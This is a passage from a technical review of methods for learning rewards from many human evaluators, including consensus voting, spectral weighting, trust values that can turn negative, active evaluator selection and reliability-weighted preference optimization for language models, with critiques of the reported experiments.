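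For the maze games, Ji and Chen argue that pooling failed because different coaches gave conflicting labels to similar behaviour. But the two methods may also differ in the range of play each reward model had to score. The pooled model had to score play by every coach's agent. The researchers probably ran the vote separately on each person's recordings. If so, each consensus reward trained only on play by the agent it was later used to train. To see which difference mattered, a researcher could train one reward model on all the recordings, with the panel's vote shares as labels.

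### Who cast the winning votes

Ji and Chen divided the 50 coaches into three groups by test score and calculated each group's share of the votes for the winning side. The last column of the table gives the expected shares if the top, middle and bottom groups sided with the winner on 90%, 75% and 60% of pairs.

| Group | Share of voters | Bowling | Treasure game | Hide-and-seek | Hypothetical case |
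|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% | 36% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% | 40% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% | 24% |

Each group's share of the winning votes is almost the same as its share of voters, so Ji and Chen conclude that no group dominates the vote. Voting works as well with all 50 coaches as with the top 15. They attribute this to voting diluting the noise from less consistent coaches while keeping what is useful in their feedback.

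The table is poor evidence for that answer. If low scorers' votes were much noisier, they would lose more often, and the bottom group's share would be well below 30%. Only hide-and-seek shows a hint of this. There, if the average coach's model sided with the winner on 75% of pairs, the top group's models did so on about 77% and the bottom group's on about 72%.

The treasure game fits the explanation worst. Single-coach models performed poorly there when Ji and Chen included all 50 coaches, and in CREW, test scores predicted performance best in this game. Yet the top and bottom groups have almost identical shares. A simpler reading of the table is that test scores barely predict whether a coach's model agrees with the consensus.

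Voting could still filter out noise from individual coaches. Test scores are only a rough guide to how well someone coaches, so each group probably contains both careful and careless people, and the group totals hide their differences. A table with one row per coach would show whether the panel consistently outvoted some of them.

Two groups can also agree with the consensus equally often but differ in how often they are right. Suppose the consensus is right on 80% of pairs. The top group agrees with it on 85% of those pairs and 35% of the rest, while the bottom group agrees with it on 75% of both. Overall, each group agrees with the consensus on 75% of pairs, but the top group is right on 81% and the bottom group on only 65%. The researchers could check for this difference because a program can work out which of two clips brought an agent closer to a visible treasure.

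Ties could also hide differences between groups, because half votes pull each group's share of the winning votes towards its share of voters. Ji and Chen do not explain how they count half votes.

It is also possible that the weaker coaches' models put most clips in the right order but made the reward gaps between them too large or too small. An agent trained directly on such a model would perform worse, but the vote discards the size of the gaps and the consensus reward learns new ones. Voting would then help by correcting the scale of the rewards, even if the votes were equally noisy in every group.

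The similar results for the top 15 and all 50 are also hard to interpret because the better coaches had already trained better agents by the time the coaching stopped. If the weaker agents later caught up, the consensus reward may have been especially useful to them, or both groups may have approached the limit of what the learning algorithm could achieve in 50 minutes. Training time alone doesn't explain the similarity, since GUIDE's agents had the same 50 minutes and the top 15 still did better, though GUIDE's agents may have been further from the limit.

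Ji and Chen could separate the effect of the voters from that of the starting agents by training every agent three times, once each with votes from the top 15, the bottom 15 and all 50. Comparing each agent's results across the three panels would show how much the choice of voters matters, and comparing different agents under the same panel would show how much of the original head start remained.

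### Many people or many models

Voting adds 49 people, but it also replaces one neural network with 50. Networks trained on the same data still give somewhat different scores because training starts from random weights. A vote smooths out these random differences even if every network learned from the same coach, much as averaging did for Christiano and colleagues.

The missing control is a vote among 50 models of one coach. To see why it matters, suppose part of the error in a model's reward comes from the coach, with variance C, and part from randomness in training, with variance T. If the errors are independent and no bias is shared, the variance of the average is C + T for one model, C + T/50 for 50 models of one coach, and (C + T)/50 for one model from each of 50 coaches. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the variance) in two hypothetical cases.

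| Models that are averaged | Coaches differ a lot (C = 2, T = 1) | Training is erratic (C = 0.2, T = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| One model of one coach | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 50 models of one coach | 1.42 | 0.51 |
| One model from each of 50 coaches | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ji and Chen compared the first row with the last, which are the same in both cases. Only the middle row shows whether the improvement needs many people. In the second case, a developer could get most of the benefit from a single coach. The formula applies to averaged scores, so it is only a rough guide to votes, but the same problem arises with votes too.

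Even a small version of this control would be informative. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes a human study that trained five reward models for each participant, but it used each model to train a separate agent and did not combine them by vote. With five models per coach, Ji and Chen could have compared a vote among one person's five models with a vote among five people's models.

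Voting's advantage probably doesn't come only from using more data than one coach provides. In the pooling experiment, the pooled model also learned from many coaches, and it still did worse than voting in both maze games. But this only partly answers the question, because the pooled model was a single network and voting used several.

A fairer test would divide all the recordings into five-second windows, assign these at random to 50 groups, and train a model on each group. The models would then vote as before. This panel would have the same data and the same number of networks as the real one, but no model would represent a particular person. If it did as well as the real panel, there would be no evidence that keeping the coaches separate had helped. If the real panel did better, the amount of data and the number of networks could not explain the advantage.

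Researchers could run these controls without recruiting anyone, because *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) provides 31 gigabytes of data from the experiments under an open licence. They could also use recordings like these to study sabotage. Ji and Chen describe some participants as inconsistent or even disengaged, but they report nobody who tried to mislead an agent, and they did not simulate such a person. Reversing the votes of a few models would show how many saboteurs the panel could tolerate.

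## Simulated crowds with careless and adversarial evaluators

In a simulated crowd, a program answers the comparisons in place of people, using a reward that the researchers wrote. The researchers therefore know the right answer to every comparison and can measure how far the learned reward differs from the true one. They can also decide how careless each evaluator is and add any number of adversarial ones. Simulated answers cost almost nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment with hundreds of different crowds.

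The simplest simulated evaluator always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, gave each evaluator three faults. Before any accidental slips, the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}, \qquad G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r(A_t)$$

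where r(A_t) is the true reward at moment t of a clip with H moments. The rationality coefficient β ranges from 0.1 to 10. If G differs by 0.5 between two clips, an evaluator at the bottom of that range picks the better one 51% of the time, and one at the top 99%. The number γ, between 0.98 and 1, makes evaluators short-sighted by giving earlier moments less weight. At 0.98, the first moment of a 50-step clip counts 37% as much as the last. Finally, each evaluator has a fixed chance, up to 20%, of giving the wrong answer by accident, however large the gap.

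Chhan and colleagues chose these ranges so that most evaluators get between 15% and 40% of pairs wrong, close to the 12% to 37% in an earlier study of people. But the simulated errors are mostly independent, with nothing like a camera angle that misleads the whole crowd. Short-sightedness is the only bias that pushes everyone's judgments in the same direction, since no evaluator gives extra weight to the beginning of a clip.

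### Simulated evaluators compared with real ones

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared a program's labels with those of a real crowd. A simulated two-legged walker learned to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds of feedback, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the training program used a sample of the majority's choices. Other walkers learned from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

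The table shows the walkers' true reward as a fraction of what a walker trained directly on the true reward earned.

| Task | During feedback: people | During feedback: program | After the last round: people | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The people and the program did about equally well while the feedback lasted. Afterwards, the walkers trained on people's labels fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have trouble guiding an agent once its behaviour is close to the target.

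In the first round, people and the program labeled the same clips of mostly random movement, and people's labels produced better walkers on all three tasks, with a score of 0.87 against 0.69 for walking. Yet the crowd's majority agreed with the program on only 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think people did better because they could call two clips equally good, while the program never recorded a tie.

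The late rounds for standing look like a case of shared bias. By then, people agreed with one another on most pairs, but their majority matched the program less than it did in the other two tasks. Their idea of good standing may have differed from the one in the program's reward. Whatever the reason, adding people would not have closed the gap. Agreement was also a poor guide to which labels to keep. In a test after the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave a score of 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs.

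The program in this study made no mistakes, so the comparison tests whether a written reward can stand in for what people want, but not whether simulated carelessness resembles real carelessness.

### Weights from the covariance of votes

Chhan and colleagues wanted to give better evaluators more weight without knowing in advance which ones were better. They used a method that Parisi, Strino and colleagues introduced in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) for combining programs that classify data. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, it estimates reliability from agreement alone, but it doesn't need provisional answers to start from.

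A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If each clip is better half of the time and evaluators err independently, the covariance of two people's votes is (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1), the same product that links their reliabilities to their agreement rate. In the panel of one expert (right 90% of the time) and four weaker evaluators (60%), the covariance is 0.16 between the expert and any weaker evaluator, and 0.04 between any two weaker evaluators. Every entry in the covariance table is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. These numbers are 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for everyone else, and the table's leading eigenvector recovers them up to a common factor.

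To find the weights, a program starts by setting them all equal. For each evaluator, it multiplies their covariance with every other evaluator by that other evaluator's current weight, then adds the results to get the new weight. It repeats this until the proportions between the weights settle. Evaluators who tend to agree with highly weighted people gain weight, and those who tend to contradict them end up with negative weights.

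These weights approximate the ideal log-odds weights, and they are least accurate for very reliable evaluators. The expert's vote counts 4 times as much as each of the others, but the ideal ratio is 5.4. When all four others oppose the expert, the weighted vote is tied, whereas the best rule would follow the expert. If a coin flip settles these ties, the weighted vote is right 89.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rule and 78.6% for an equal vote.

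The raw diagonal entries of the table are 1 because everyone agrees perfectly with themselves, but the formula would give 0.64 for the expert and 0.04 for the others. Parisi and colleagues replace the raw entries with estimates. Without this correction, the expert's weight in this panel is only 1.66 times that of the others, and the result is always the same as in an equal vote. The diagonal matters less in a large crowd, where each row has many other entries. Chhan and colleagues mention no correction, so their results for smaller crowds may understate what the method can do.

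The experiment used 100 random crowds of each size, with 7, 11 or 15 evaluators, who judged clips of a simulated walker. In about 90% of the crowds, the weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points. It also beat the best individual evaluator in nearly all the crowds. The advantage over the majority vote was similar for all three sizes but grew with the spread in evaluator quality, as expected, since equally reliable evaluators should get equal weights.

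Chhan and colleagues tested whether a few percentage points of label accuracy affect an agent's performance by training agents on three movement tasks with two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate than the majority vote. Agents trained on the weighted labels did better on all three tasks, and on two of them did nearly as well as agents trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, the two votes were about equally accurate, and the agents' performance differed less. Chhan and colleagues suggest that the benefit compounds because a better reward in the early rounds improves later learning.

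The first crowd was a favourable choice, since 4 points is near the top of the usual range. The gain would probably be smaller in a typical crowd. The reported averages also cover only six of the ten runs for each method, because Chhan and colleagues dropped the two best and the two worst.

Spectral weighting requires a lot of labeling from real people, because in this design all 15 have to judge every pair. Pref-GUIDE's panel would avoid that labeling, since its reward models already vote on every pair.

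### Four evaluators with a different goal

The same weights can sometimes show which evaluators have a different goal from the majority. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 evaluators judging a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven preferred the clip in which it moved forward faster, and four preferred the one in which it jumped higher. After 25,000 steps of the robot's training, the weights fell into two groups, divided near zero, but after 100,000 steps the groups had merged.

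The clips changed during training, while the evaluators' goals stayed the same. Early on, faster attempts tended to be slightly lower, so the two groups often disagreed. Later, the robot had learned to combine speed and height, and a better attempt was usually faster and higher.

If everyone answers without error and the faster clip is also the higher one in a fraction a of the pairs, the votes of speed and height evaluators have a covariance of 2a − 1. At a = 45%, a height evaluator's weight is −0.16 times a speed evaluator's. At a = 95%, the ratio is 0.95, and a few random errors would hide the difference between the two weights.

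A developer looking for minority groups should therefore use clips that force a choice between goals. The disagreement could return if the robot had to hop under a low ceiling. Chhan and colleagues had also trained the robot on the average of the two rewards. If they had trained it on speed alone, it might have kept producing clips that the crowd disagreed about.

In a larger test with 110 speed evaluators and 40 height evaluators, a clustering program automatically found two groups at the early stage and one at the later stage. When Chhan and colleagues then combined the votes within each of the two groups, the labels were wrong on about 1% of pairs for the minority and on none for the majority.

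A weight near zero does not distinguish an evaluator who guesses from one who consistently pursues an unrelated goal. Unlike guessers, evaluators who share a goal agree with one another. Parisi and colleagues prove that a group with its own target makes the covariance table a combination of two patterns instead of one, so the second eigenvector can help identify the group.

They call such a group a cartel and show that spectral weighting can ignore a small one entirely. Whether a cartel is small enough depends on how consistently its members follow its target, as well as on how many members it has. If that target is unrelated to the truth, the leading eigenvector belongs to whichever side has the larger total of (2p − 1)², where p for a cartel member is how often they follow the cartel's target.

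Suppose 80 honest evaluators are right 70% of the time and a cartel of 20 follows its target 95% of the time. The honest evaluators' total is 80 × 0.16 = 12.8, and the cartel's is 20 × 0.81 = 16.2. Spectral weighting would give the cartel all the weight and be right only half the time. A plain majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, because the honest evaluators' errors would mostly cancel. Spectral weighting is therefore risky when a minority is much more consistent than everyone else.

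### Trust that can turn negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, weight evaluators without asking any two of them to judge the same pair. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, holds no vote. It fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and, at the same time, a trust value α to each evaluator:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

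This is the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient, except that the coefficient can be negative. Each comparison moves evaluator k's trust in proportion to

$$(y - P_k)\,(R(A) - R(B))$$

where y is the preference label. Trust rises when the evaluator sides with the current reward more often than the model predicted, and falls when they do so less often. The table shows the average push if the reward model correctly puts A ahead by 1 and every trust value is currently zero.

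| Evaluator | Picks A | Average push on trust | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 73% | +0.23 | 1 |
| Guessing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 27% | −0.23 | −1 |

When an evaluator's trust is negative, their labels count in reverse. A label's pull on the reward gap is α(y − P). If an adversarial evaluator with a trust of −1 picks B, the pull is −1 × (0 − 0.27) = +0.27, so the label for B increases A's lead.

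An evaluator who guesses can still distort the reward if their trust value has fallen only partway to zero. Hosseini and colleagues therefore rescale the trust values so that the largest has size 1, then further reduce the weight of each evaluator's labels as trust approaches zero. At a trust of 0.3, a label has roughly 9% of full weight instead of 30%. They tested this on a simulated walker with two reliable evaluators, two who guessed and one adversary. The walker earned about 950 points per attempt with the extra weighting and about 550 without it. A version that modeled each evaluator as having a fixed chance of reporting the wrong label, similar to Dawid and Skene's model, reached about 850 before dropping to 700.

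### Why the majority sets the direction

As with Dawid and Skene's method, we cannot tell from the labels alone whether most evaluators are reliable or adversarial. The predictions depend only on trust multiplied by the reward gap, so reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the fit unchanged. An agent trained on the reversed rewards would learn the opposite of the intended behaviour.

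More labels cannot settle this, so TriTrust-PBRL follows the majority of evaluators. The reward model initially scores every clip zero, and every evaluator starts with the same positive trust, so the first update weights all labels equally, as in ordinary pooling. If three evaluators' labels favour the true reward and a fourth's oppose it, this update moves the model towards the true reward. Trust then rises for the three and falls for the fourth, which reinforces that movement. With one reliable evaluator and three adversaries, the same process reinforces movement away from the true reward.

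Hosseini and colleagues tested this 200 times for each of three small crowds, using artificial data in which each evaluator judged a separate set of 256 pairs. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Crowd | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
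| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

They attribute the failures in the last column to the arbitrary direction of the random start. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half of the time, much more than 18%. Their settings suggest another cause. A large random reward makes confident predictions that the labels do not support, so the first update lowers trust in every evaluator. A rough calculation from their update rule gives an average drop of about 0.04 from a starting trust of 0.01, so most trust values would become negative and the model would learn the reverse of the majority's preferences. This would also explain why the random start did best when most evaluators were adversarial.

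A smaller random start causes much less trouble. When the start was about the scale of an ordinary untrained network, the learned reward pointed the right way in at least 92% of runs for every crowd in which reliable evaluators outnumbered adversarial ones.

A larger experiment covered all 66 ways to divide ten evaluators into reliable, guessing and adversarial ones. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered adversarial ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it learned the reversed reward when adversaries were in the majority. Guessers made little difference, although a large number of them made the results less clear-cut when reliable and adversarial evaluators were nearly equal in number. Reliable evaluators therefore don't have to be a majority, and four can be enough against two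 adversaries and four guessers.

When an adversary's preferences were weaker, their trust value was closer to zero but still negative. An evaluator who randomly reversed their answers half of the time had a trust value near zero, and one who did so a quarter of the time had a slightly positive value. In all of these tests, three reliable evaluators kept the reward's direction correct.

### Robots with one adversary among four evaluators

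Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with three reliable evaluators and one adversary, each judging different pairs. In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that pools all labels, stayed near zero. MCP, which blends comparisons to soften the effect of wrong labels, also stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out labels that look wrong, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate.

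In a running task where the fourth evaluator reversed every preference, TriTrust-PBRL earned about 800 points and the best of the other three methods earned 570. When the fourth evaluator guessed at random instead, all the methods learned something and the differences were smaller.

An adversary harms pooling more than a guesser does, partly because it shifts the expected label further. If the other three evaluators always agree on a pair, an adversary lowers the expected label from 1 to 0.75, while a guesser lowers it only to 0.875. One adversary among four therefore flattens a pooled reward as much as two guessers would.

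Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP are designed for scattered errors, not a systematic adversary. A vote among four reward models, one per evaluator, would be a more useful comparison for consensus rewards. The three reliable models should outvote the adversary's on most pairs, with no need for trust values. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 85% depends on reversing the adversary's labels and how much on tracking who gave each label.

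A consistent adversary can be more useful than a guesser, because the method can reverse the adversary's answers but can't extract information from random ones. In Hosseini and colleagues' walking experiment, with 500 comparisons in total, a crowd of two reliable evaluators and three guessers produced a walker that earned 263 points. Replacing one guesser with an adversary raised this to 533. If the evaluators shared the work equally, the replacement increased the number of informative comparisons from 200 to 300.

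The adversary helped in three of the four such pairs of crowds, by 98 points on average at 500 comparisons and 36 points at 1,000. By 3,000 comparisons the advantage had disappeared. These averages come from five runs per crowd, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### When reliability depends on the situation

A single trust value has the same weakness as a single reliability score when evaluators are good at different things. If someone is right 90% of the time about walking and 10% of the time about jumping, their trust value could fall to zero, even though both sets of answers are informative.

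Yan and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, modelled labellers whose accuracy depends on what they are labelling. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, applied the idea to reward learning, but they specified their simulated evaluators' expertise in advance. Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*, learn the expertise from the comparisons. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method replaces the single coefficient with a function β_i(s), evaluator i's expertise in situation s, and learns it together with the reward.

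Czempin and colleagues do not allow negative expertise, and they use a trusted set of labels to choose the final version of the model. These restrictions avoid a problem that arises when trust can be negative. If such trust could also change freely from one situation to another, the learned reward could fit the data while being right for walking and reversed for jumping. Reliable evaluators would then have to outnumber adversarial ones in every kind of situation, including rare ones with few labels.

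*PrefMoE* (2026) handles varied judgements without a reliability score for each person. It trains several reward networks, which can specialise in different patterns of preference, and a router that weights them according to the behaviour being judged. The experiments used comparisons from 100 real people, and the benefit grew with the diversity of the crowd. The method also remained robust when the researchers reversed an extra 10% to 30% of the labels, but random reversals are a weaker test than including a person who reverses every answer.

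### Choosing whom to ask

If evaluators differ in quality and price, a developer can save money by choosing whom to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) study a system that must decide at each step whether to act on the information it has or pay someone for a comparison. One example is a program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask several professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. The professors range from one who answers at random to one who is almost always right. Planning when and whom to ask worked better than asking on a fixed schedule or choosing professors at random.

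*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, by Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, shows that the most consistent professor is not always the best one to ask. Suppose one conference always has middling papers, while another has the best kind half of the time and the worst kind the other half. A perfectly consistent professor's choices rank the three kinds but don't show whether middling papers are closer in value to the best or the worst. A less consistent professor might prefer the best kind to the middling kind 60% of the time, and the middling kind to the worst 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply reward gaps of 0.41 and 2.20, so middling papers are nearly as good as the best and the first conference is the better choice.

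This works only if the professor is asked often enough and makes more mistakes when the gap is small. It also helps to know how consistent each professor is. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier version of the work by Freedman and colleagues, describes how to estimate consistency from the answers. In its simulations, the typical error was about 0.25 on a scale where the more consistent of two teachers scored 1, so a person's consistency could easily be misjudged.

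Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose which actions to ask trainers about and estimate the trainers' reliability as the answers arrive. Their agent also receives an ordinary reward from the task. Four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, told the agent whether its actions were correct. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the agent had to keep patients' blood glucose within a healthy range.

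| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The figures show the share of time in the healthy range during training. Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing the questions added another 5 to 8 percentage points.

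In a separate test on a simple video game, the agent still learned well when the feedback was right only 20% of the time, if it estimated the feedback's reliability instead of assuming it was 80%. There was no reliable majority of trainers to correct this feedback. The agent probably succeeded because the game's own reward gave it independent evidence of which actions worked. A small set of comparisons with known answers could provide such evidence in TriTrust-PBRL, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside evidence of this kind to remove the need for a reliable majority.

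Gains from choosing questions may not carry over to real crowds. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learned efficiently from perfect simulated labels. On labels from real crowds, neither it nor any competing method did better by choosing questions than by asking random ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's preferences may have followed several patterns, which the methods could not represent.

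### Adversaries outside the simulations

The simulated adversaries are also easier to catch than a careful saboteur would be, because they reverse their preferences everywhere or at random. Someone who understood the method could answer honestly on 95% of pairs and lie only about the few that mattered, such as clips in which a robot's arm passes close to a person. Their trust would stay high, so their lies would count almost as much as anyone else's honest answers. Other evaluators could outvote them only if enough had judged similar clips.

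A shared bias can have the same effect without any intent to deceive, because otherwise reliable evaluators act like adversaries on the clips that mislead them. The result of 99% correct directions doesn't cover this case, because each simulated evaluator was consistently reliable, random or adversarial across all pairs.

The simulations also assume a single true reward, so they treat all consistent disagreement as error to be corrected. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing the labels of people with legitimate minority views could override valid preferences. In the hopping experiment, the four evaluators who preferred height judged height correctly. Under TriTrust-PBRL, any early clips that traded height for speed would have pushed trust in these evaluators below zero, and the method would have counted their votes for higher jumps as votes for lower ones.

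## Evidence from language-model preference data

Chatbot developers collect preferences under very different conditions from those in the coaching experiments. Each of Ji and Chen's coaches gave hundreds of scores. In MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, the 10,461 pairs are divided among 227 evaluators, some of whom judged very few. Many other datasets don't record who gave which label, so nobody can fit a model to each person. Chatbot developers also have no game score for checking whether a learned reward is right.

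Developers often know little about how carefully their evaluators work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats labelling as a contract in which the company pays for careful judgement but cannot directly observe it. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose the people who labelled its widely used 2022 dataset mainly for their sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, and did not filter them by how often they agreed. ChatGPT sometimes asks users which of two answers to their own question is better. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that the company can't add test questions or repeat old ones, because the users decide what to ask.

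Without a true reward, researchers usually use another language model to judge the result. In AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own answers. The benchmark reports how often the trained model wins, and a length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder questions. A method can score well on either by moving a model towards the judge's preferences rather than people's.

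### Weighting pairs by how far reliable evaluators agree

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO, is a method that Huang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It starts with Dawid and Skene's procedure, which estimates each evaluator's reliability and the most probable answer for each pair. It drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie. For each remaining pair, it takes the share P of the reliability-weighted vote that went to one side, ignoring ties, and calculates the consistency

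$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

An even split has a consistency of 0 and a unanimous vote has 1. The pair's weight in training is

$$\tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. The table shows the results for five equally reliable evaluators.

| Vote | Consistency | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
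| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues object that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, but their own formula separates the two only modestly. Consistency is never negative, so even the most disputed pair gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one, whatever the value of λ. A small λ also removes the difference between 4–1 and 5–0.

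A weight also works differently from a vote share, because a majority label with a weight of 0.51 still moves the predicted probability towards 100%, only less strongly.

The tests used direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, IPO and SimPO. These methods train the chatbot without a reward model, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, usually relative to the original model. The tests therefore evaluate the labels and weights but not a separate consensus reward. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B, a small open model that scored 30.3% before this training.

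| Training method | MultiPref, plain | MultiPref, RGPO | HelpSteer2, plain | HelpSteer2, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |

RGPO improved 32 of 36 results when a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the other benchmark scores are included. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. On HelpSteer2, plain SimPO lowered Llama-3's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%, while SimPO with RGPO reached 26.1%. This 20-point gain, the largest of all, therefore only partly reversed a loss caused by plain SimPO. The next largest gain came with Qwen on MultiPref, where plain SimPO had already worked well and RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length control from 69.1% to 85.4%. With DPO and IPO, length-controlled win rates rose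 by 0 to 3 points.

Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. When Huang and colleagues trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-controlled win rate was still 37.5% without the weights, but 35.8% when they kept the weights and used plain votes as labels. Using the raw consistency as the weight, which almost eliminates 3–2 pairs, gave 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. Disputed pairs may therefore contain useful information, though Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the smaller weights made training too weak.

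Better labels may not be the whole explanation either, because RGPO also drops many more pairs as ties. Plain voting dropped 12% of pairs as ties on both datasets, while RGPO dropped 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Removing the pairs on which evaluators reported the least confidence gave a win rate of only 36.1%, so not every filter works as well as RGPO's. A better-matched control would drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the closest plain votes.

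The HelpSteer2 results raise more doubt about whether it is necessary to estimate each person's reliability. That dataset has no evaluator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as an evaluator, as if one person had given every first label and another every second. The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, compared with 0.33 for guessing. These differences might reflect how the dataset's makers ordered the labels. Yet RGPO improved DPO about as much here as on MultiPref, where the identities were real.

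### Judging a label without a second evaluator

RGPO needs several judgements of every pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, need only one, because they use the language model in training as the second opinion. Suppose an evaluator has reliability η, and the model currently gives the evaluator's recorded preference a probability of p. The chance that the label is correct is then

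$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training gives weight w to the recorded choice and 1 − w to the other. For an evaluator with reliability η = 0.9, w is 0.9 when the model gives both choices equal probability. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p of 5%, w falls to 0.32, and training mostly favours the other choice. This happens whenever p is below 1 − η, which is 10% here. An evaluator's new reliability is the average w of their labels.

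The circularity is a risk because a confidently wrong model will reverse correct labels and then lower the estimated reliability of the people who gave them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with a badly misaligned starting model. They began with models that already followed instructions well.

RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight combinations of four training methods and two models, by 3.4 points on average. The largest gain, 7.0 points, came with DPO on Mistral-7B. Other values of RE-PO's two settings reduced that gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points. The chosen settings were the ones that scored best on the same benchmark, so 7.0 is probably an overestimate.

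Pref-GUIDE's vote shares may have helped only because any label below 1 stops the reward gaps from growing, and these eight tests bear on that possibility. Cao and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which makes every label less certain by the same small amount. It raised the win rate by only 0.1 points on average. At least in text, softening labels seems to help mainly when the method can tell which ones to soften.

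The datasets in those tests did not identify evaluators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as if one person had given them. It estimated a separate reliability for each evaluator only on MultiPref, which had 227. There, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3 and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral. On the other data, with one shared reliability, the gains were 3.3 and 7.0 points. Because the datasets differ, this comparison can't settle whether identifying evaluators helps, but running RE-PO on MultiPref with and without their identities would.

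In RE-PO, an evaluator's error rate is the same for easy and hard pairs, which suits accidental clicks. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, UAI 2026) instead lets the error rate depend on the reward gap between the two items. It multiplies the gap by a competency β between −1 and 1, much like the trust values of Hosseini and colleagues. An evaluator with β = 0.5 picks the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 6. This suits evaluators who struggle only with close calls.

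Their algorithm alternates between estimating rewards and competencies. With the rewards held fixed, the new competency of evaluator s is

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

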